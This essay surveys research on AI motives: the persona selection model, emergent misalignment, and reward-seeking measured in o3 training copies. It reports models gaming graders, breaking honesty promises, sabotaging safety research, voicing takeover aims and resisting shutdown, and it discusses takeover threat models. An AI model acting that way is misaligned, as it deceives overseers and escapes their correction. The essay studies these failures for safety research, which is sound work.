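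The largest gap is that Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover current systems, which aren't pure imitators. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2025 that every leading language model was a reinforcement learning agent, kept close to a predictive model by a KL penalty that can fail. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had already called the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text an academic question in 2024. Byrnes expects developers to need more than imitation to get far beyond what people know.

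To test this, a developer could save copies of one model after pre-training and after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, give them all the same opportunities to deceive people or gain control, and see when their behaviour departs from what people do in the same tests. The copy from before reinforcement learning would need careful prompting, because a model that only continues text may not attempt a test, and that could look like good behaviour.

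## Does safe AI need human-like motives?

In 2026 researchers compared copies of one model from early and late in its reinforcement learning. The later copy's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about its grader, the process that scores its answers. Whether this made the model less like a person depends partly on what motives it had before. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an account of those motives in *The Persona Selection Model*, drawing on their experience at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The idea is older than their paper, and they claim only to name it and collect the evidence.

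### One character out of many

To predict a story well, a model must predict what its characters will do, which requires some representation of what each one wants and knows. Marks and colleagues gave a pre-trained copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the finished story, David writes a lukewarm reference. The characters a model can enact, which Marks and colleagues call personas, include real people, fictional people, robots and earlier chatbots.

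Post-training (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) then refines one persona, the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. We can therefore ask what the Assistant wants, much as we ask what Hamlet wants, without assuming that the network itself wants anything.

Some of Claude's stranger remarks fit this account. When asked why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A copy of Claude that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged that goal, but it is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. So the characters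 available to Claude are mostly human, but they also include fictional machines, some of which kill people.

### What a narrow lesson teaches

The most striking evidence for the model comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although neither appeared in the training examples.

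Under the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the network starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer would plant a flaw in half of all programs, and a well-meaning one would leave such a flaw in one program in 100. The first flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises the probability from 1% to 34%. A second raises it to 96%. A malicious character would also do harm outside programming, so the misconduct spreads.

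Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security class. Both characters would comply about equally often, so the code is no evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%. In experiments, likewise, the broad misconduct did not appear when researchers kept the insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, a technique known as inoculation prompting. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, reports a similar result with Claude. Training it to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

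The persona selection model explains both why a model trained to write bad code on request behaves well without the request, and why training on unrequested bad code leads to talk of world domination. A simpler explanation of inoculation, that the model learns to write bad code only when asked, would account for only the first. The persona selection model also explains a stranger result, in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

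### Shared representations

Researchers have also looked for the personas inside the network. Wang and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, used a tool that separates a network's activity into components, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, one component was unusually active. Strengthening it increased the misconduct, and weakening it had the opposite effect. It also responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training had drawn on a kind of character the network already represented.

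Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant made models respond as if they were no longer AI assistants.

These findings show a likeness in internal representations as well as in behaviour, but they don't show that the network reaches decisions as a person does. An author, for example, can represent a villain without thinking like one. Marks and colleagues point out that the evidence may also be biased, because components carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates.

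### Evidence that fits badly

Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct after all. People rarely do this. Models have also stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. They compare the network to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so has a scientist character give the wrong figure. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender could attribute almost any inhuman behaviour to a poor portrayal.

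A coin-flip test is harder to reconcile with the theory. The researchers wrote a message in the user's voice that offered a harmless dice problem if a coin came up heads and requested help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two results about equal probability across 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

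Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the network acquired preferences of its own or that the Assistant's traits spread into everything the network writes. They also describe how a system could mislead people without any dishonest persona. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, so examining their motives would not reveal the deception.

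They therefore leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They expect that much more post-training could create goals that belong to no persona, since networks such as AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a goal without any human examples. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression was that the model did not become any less useful for predicting behaviour, but they did not measure this.

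### Learning to please the grader

A model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that aims for a high score whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

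Their method trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describes how an AI system behaves, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and measure how often each uses a given style f:

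gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't)

R is the share of answers that use the style, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over users'. The test sets the two against each other because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

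They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

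| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured completion | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

On 14 sets of programming tasks, copies from later in training also sided more with the grader's preferred style. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, so the late copy hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever it read.

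The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and all the copies came from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. So this kind of training doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, at least not enough for the test to detect. What the training rewards seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests sided with the grader far more than the original did. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

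### Why varied training might spread the habit

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast it does so under a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

π is the share of answers that show a behaviour, and Ā is how much better than average those answers score. κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up, and Δθ is how much the logarithm of the behaviour's weight grows in one batch. Suppose κη is 1. A habit that appears in 1% of answers and has an advantage of 2 gains 0.02 per batch, while a habit that appears in half of them with an advantage of only 0.5 gains 0.25. A common habit with a small advantage can therefore grow faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

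The report found that behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became much more or less common during training. Accounting for how strongly the reward favoured each behaviour improved the predictions. This fits the persona selection model's claim that later training draws on what is already there, but it also means that a model that starts with a good character may not keep it.

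*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that task variety is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets practice from 10 attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader will check could benefit from all 10,000.

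The toy model assumes that lessons about graders carry over from one task to another and that thinking about the grader helps. Commenters on the post questioned this. One suggested that task-specific habits might be easier to learn, and another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants also helps with almost every task. If graders always rewarded what users wanted, this habit would earn as much reward as thinking about the grader. Training favours reward-seeking wherever the grader makes a mistake that a model can predict, so better graders should weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking even if the tasks stay just as varied.

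### Less human, or differently motivated?

The o3 results show a change in motive, in the limited sense that the model's behaviour came to depend on something different. But Højmark and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, so the results don't establish that the model became less human-like. Students learn what an examiner likes, and employees break promises to meet a target, so a model that does the same may have moved from one recognisable human type to a worse one.

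Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models slightly worse at predicting what participants in psychology experiments would choose. But the study measured behaviour, not motives, so a model could score well on it and still be a reward-seeker.

Neither result shows whether the new motive belongs to the Assistant. The reward-seeker might be a persona, like an ambitious student, or the network might have learned to adjust whichever persona it is playing to suit the grader. Researchers could identify the components that are active when a model defers to its grader, then check whether those components responded to text about people trying to please examiners before post-training. If they did, the motive probably came from human text.

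*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that reward can select very different characters from the same starting model, and can also lead to behaviour that resembles no character. In 60 runs, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters rated its own answers and learned from the ratings. Some runs ended with recognisable characters, including a party loyalist and one that professed love for the universe. Another run produced a jumble of hyphenated words, and another earned high ratings by declaring in its answers that they deserved full marks. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project.

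### The argument from alien drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the motives which emerge from training will be much stranger than a wish to please examiners. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs their central argument roughly as follows:

1. Methods like today's will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
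2. What such a system wants most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent system would be able to take over the world and bring this about.

If all three are true, building superintelligence with such methods leads to catastrophe.

A numerical example illustrates the second premise. Suppose people judge a life by its comfort multiplied by its variety, and there are 10 units of effort to divide between the two. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A machine that has learned to maximise comfort alone puts all 10 units into comfort, and people value the result at 10 × 0 = 0. With little power, the machine might only make people's chairs softer, because the harm comes from optimising a slightly wrong goal as far as possible.

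The machine in this example isn't very alien, since many people value comfort. Carlsmith points out that the argument works equally well if we replace "strange" with "not exactly right". A human-like AI with a minor flaw would then be as dangerous as an alien one, so making motives more human-like does not solve the problem of extreme optimisation.

Carlsmith is unsure about the first premise. Natural selection couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. But language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are before developers begin to shape their motives. This makes honesty available as a goal, though knowing what it is doesn't make a system honest. Carlsmith also observes that when models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as completing a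 task or avoiding harm.

The evidence on emergent misalignment supports this point, because the misconduct involved a component that also responds to villains in ordinary text. Reward-seeking fits the first premise better, because nobody intended it and training appears to have strengthened it. Yet researchers can describe it in a sentence and test for it, so it is hardly a tangle of strange drives, though they may be finding the motives that are easiest to describe. Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that current systems would seem to have alien motives if we understood them properly, and cites some very odd reasoning that models wrote in tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI. No experiment on current models tests what happens when a superintelligent system optimises its goals without limit.

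### Rejecting the harmful option

Carlsmith's main reply is that developers should build a system that follows instructions safely, not one they would trust to optimise the whole future. He argues that the motives that matter most for following instructions safely are those that make the system reject harmful options.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The system could reschedule clinics, which would shorten the list by 10%, secretly delete patients from the list (60%), or lock the managers out of their computers and run the hospital itself (70%). A system that optimises only for a shorter list would take over the hospital, but one that refuses to deceive people or seize control would reschedule the clinics, even if its reasons for refusing would make no sense to a person. Such a system can be safe even if its motives are wrong in other ways, as long as it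 refuses in every dangerous situation it meets.

Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though they can make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human. The comparison has limits, because a system with long-term goals may search for a harmful option that its refusals don't quite cover, while nobody expects a classifier to search for the pictures on which it fails. The hospital's system might use accurate but alarming leaflets to scare patients into cancelling their appointments. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and the possibility that a system might pretend to have safe motives during training. Human-like motives have a practical advantage over alien ones, because they make it easier for people to predict which options a system will reject.

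The evidence on whether refusals are reliable is mixed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, without any sign that a user was talking to an assistant, and it changed the subject every time. This is some evidence against the view that a post-trained model only predicts what characters would say. It is encouraging for Carlsmith, because the refusal extended beyond the conversations in which developers had trained it. But the late copy of o3 also had a rule about how to act, its promise to be honest, and whether it kept that promise depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. Such a rule might fail when no grader is present. That copy had received no safety training, though, so it doesn't show how reliable refusals are when developers train for them.

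Some of the motives that Carlsmith wants AI systems to have are not very human. People usually resist being killed or brainwashed, whereas a safe AI system should let its developers shut it down or retrain it. Marks and colleagues note that few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off, and suggest adding stories to the training data about AI systems that are. They also warn that a human-like Assistant might come to resent its developers if it believed they had mistreated it. On this evidence, a safe system would resemble a decent person in many respects but would need a different attitude to its own survival.

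### Personas beyond human ability

Even a suitable persona might not stay suitable. The blog post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model but argues that personas will still fail to make superintelligence safe. Suppose a robot playing a friendly character is making coffee, and a baby is in its way. The character affects which plans the robot considers and which it chooses, so it won't kick the baby aside. Human text contains many examples of how kind people treat babies, but none of how a kind superintelligence would handle choices that depend on concepts no person has ever had.

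The system would therefore have to extend its values to new cases, and the post argues that reward training would make it do so differently from people. People revise their values as they learn, through a process that nobody fully understands. A model that becomes superintelligent by solving huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems learns very differently. The post concludes that the model's values would differ from those people would reach if they grew wiser in ways they endorsed, and that even a modest difference could be fatal.

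A commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would not have a kind superintelligence to imitate either. It is unfair to compare a specific way of training AI with an unspecified ideal way of improving people, because most ways of improving them might damage their values too. Another commenter expected a model's motives to persist as its ability grew, since nothing special happens when it becomes superintelligent. On that view, the danger is a persona that was never good. A persona that hid its resentment while it was weak might act on it once it no longer had to please anyone, as some people do.

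The o3 results cast doubt on the idea that motives simply persist, because a motive grew much stronger within one training run, in a model that was far from superintelligent. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* found that changes to the reward reduced misbehaviour predictably, so developers may be able to counteract such a shift if they notice it. This finding gives some support to the commenter who told Byrnes that developers could keep training a model's character throughout reinforcement learning, though it doesn't show that the approach would work once a model's answers became too hard for people to grade.

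One commenter proposed avoiding the problem for as long as possible by building AI safety researchers of roughly human ability and having them work out how to align more capable systems. Carlsmith has a similar plan. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in machines smarter than people. If developers have to do so with early systems, he wants them to use those systems to move quickly to a safer approach. Personas are most promising at the earlier stage, when systems have roughly human ability, because human text contains many examples of conscientious researchers for a model to imitate. Developers would still have to check that reward training had not made impressing the grader the model's main motive.
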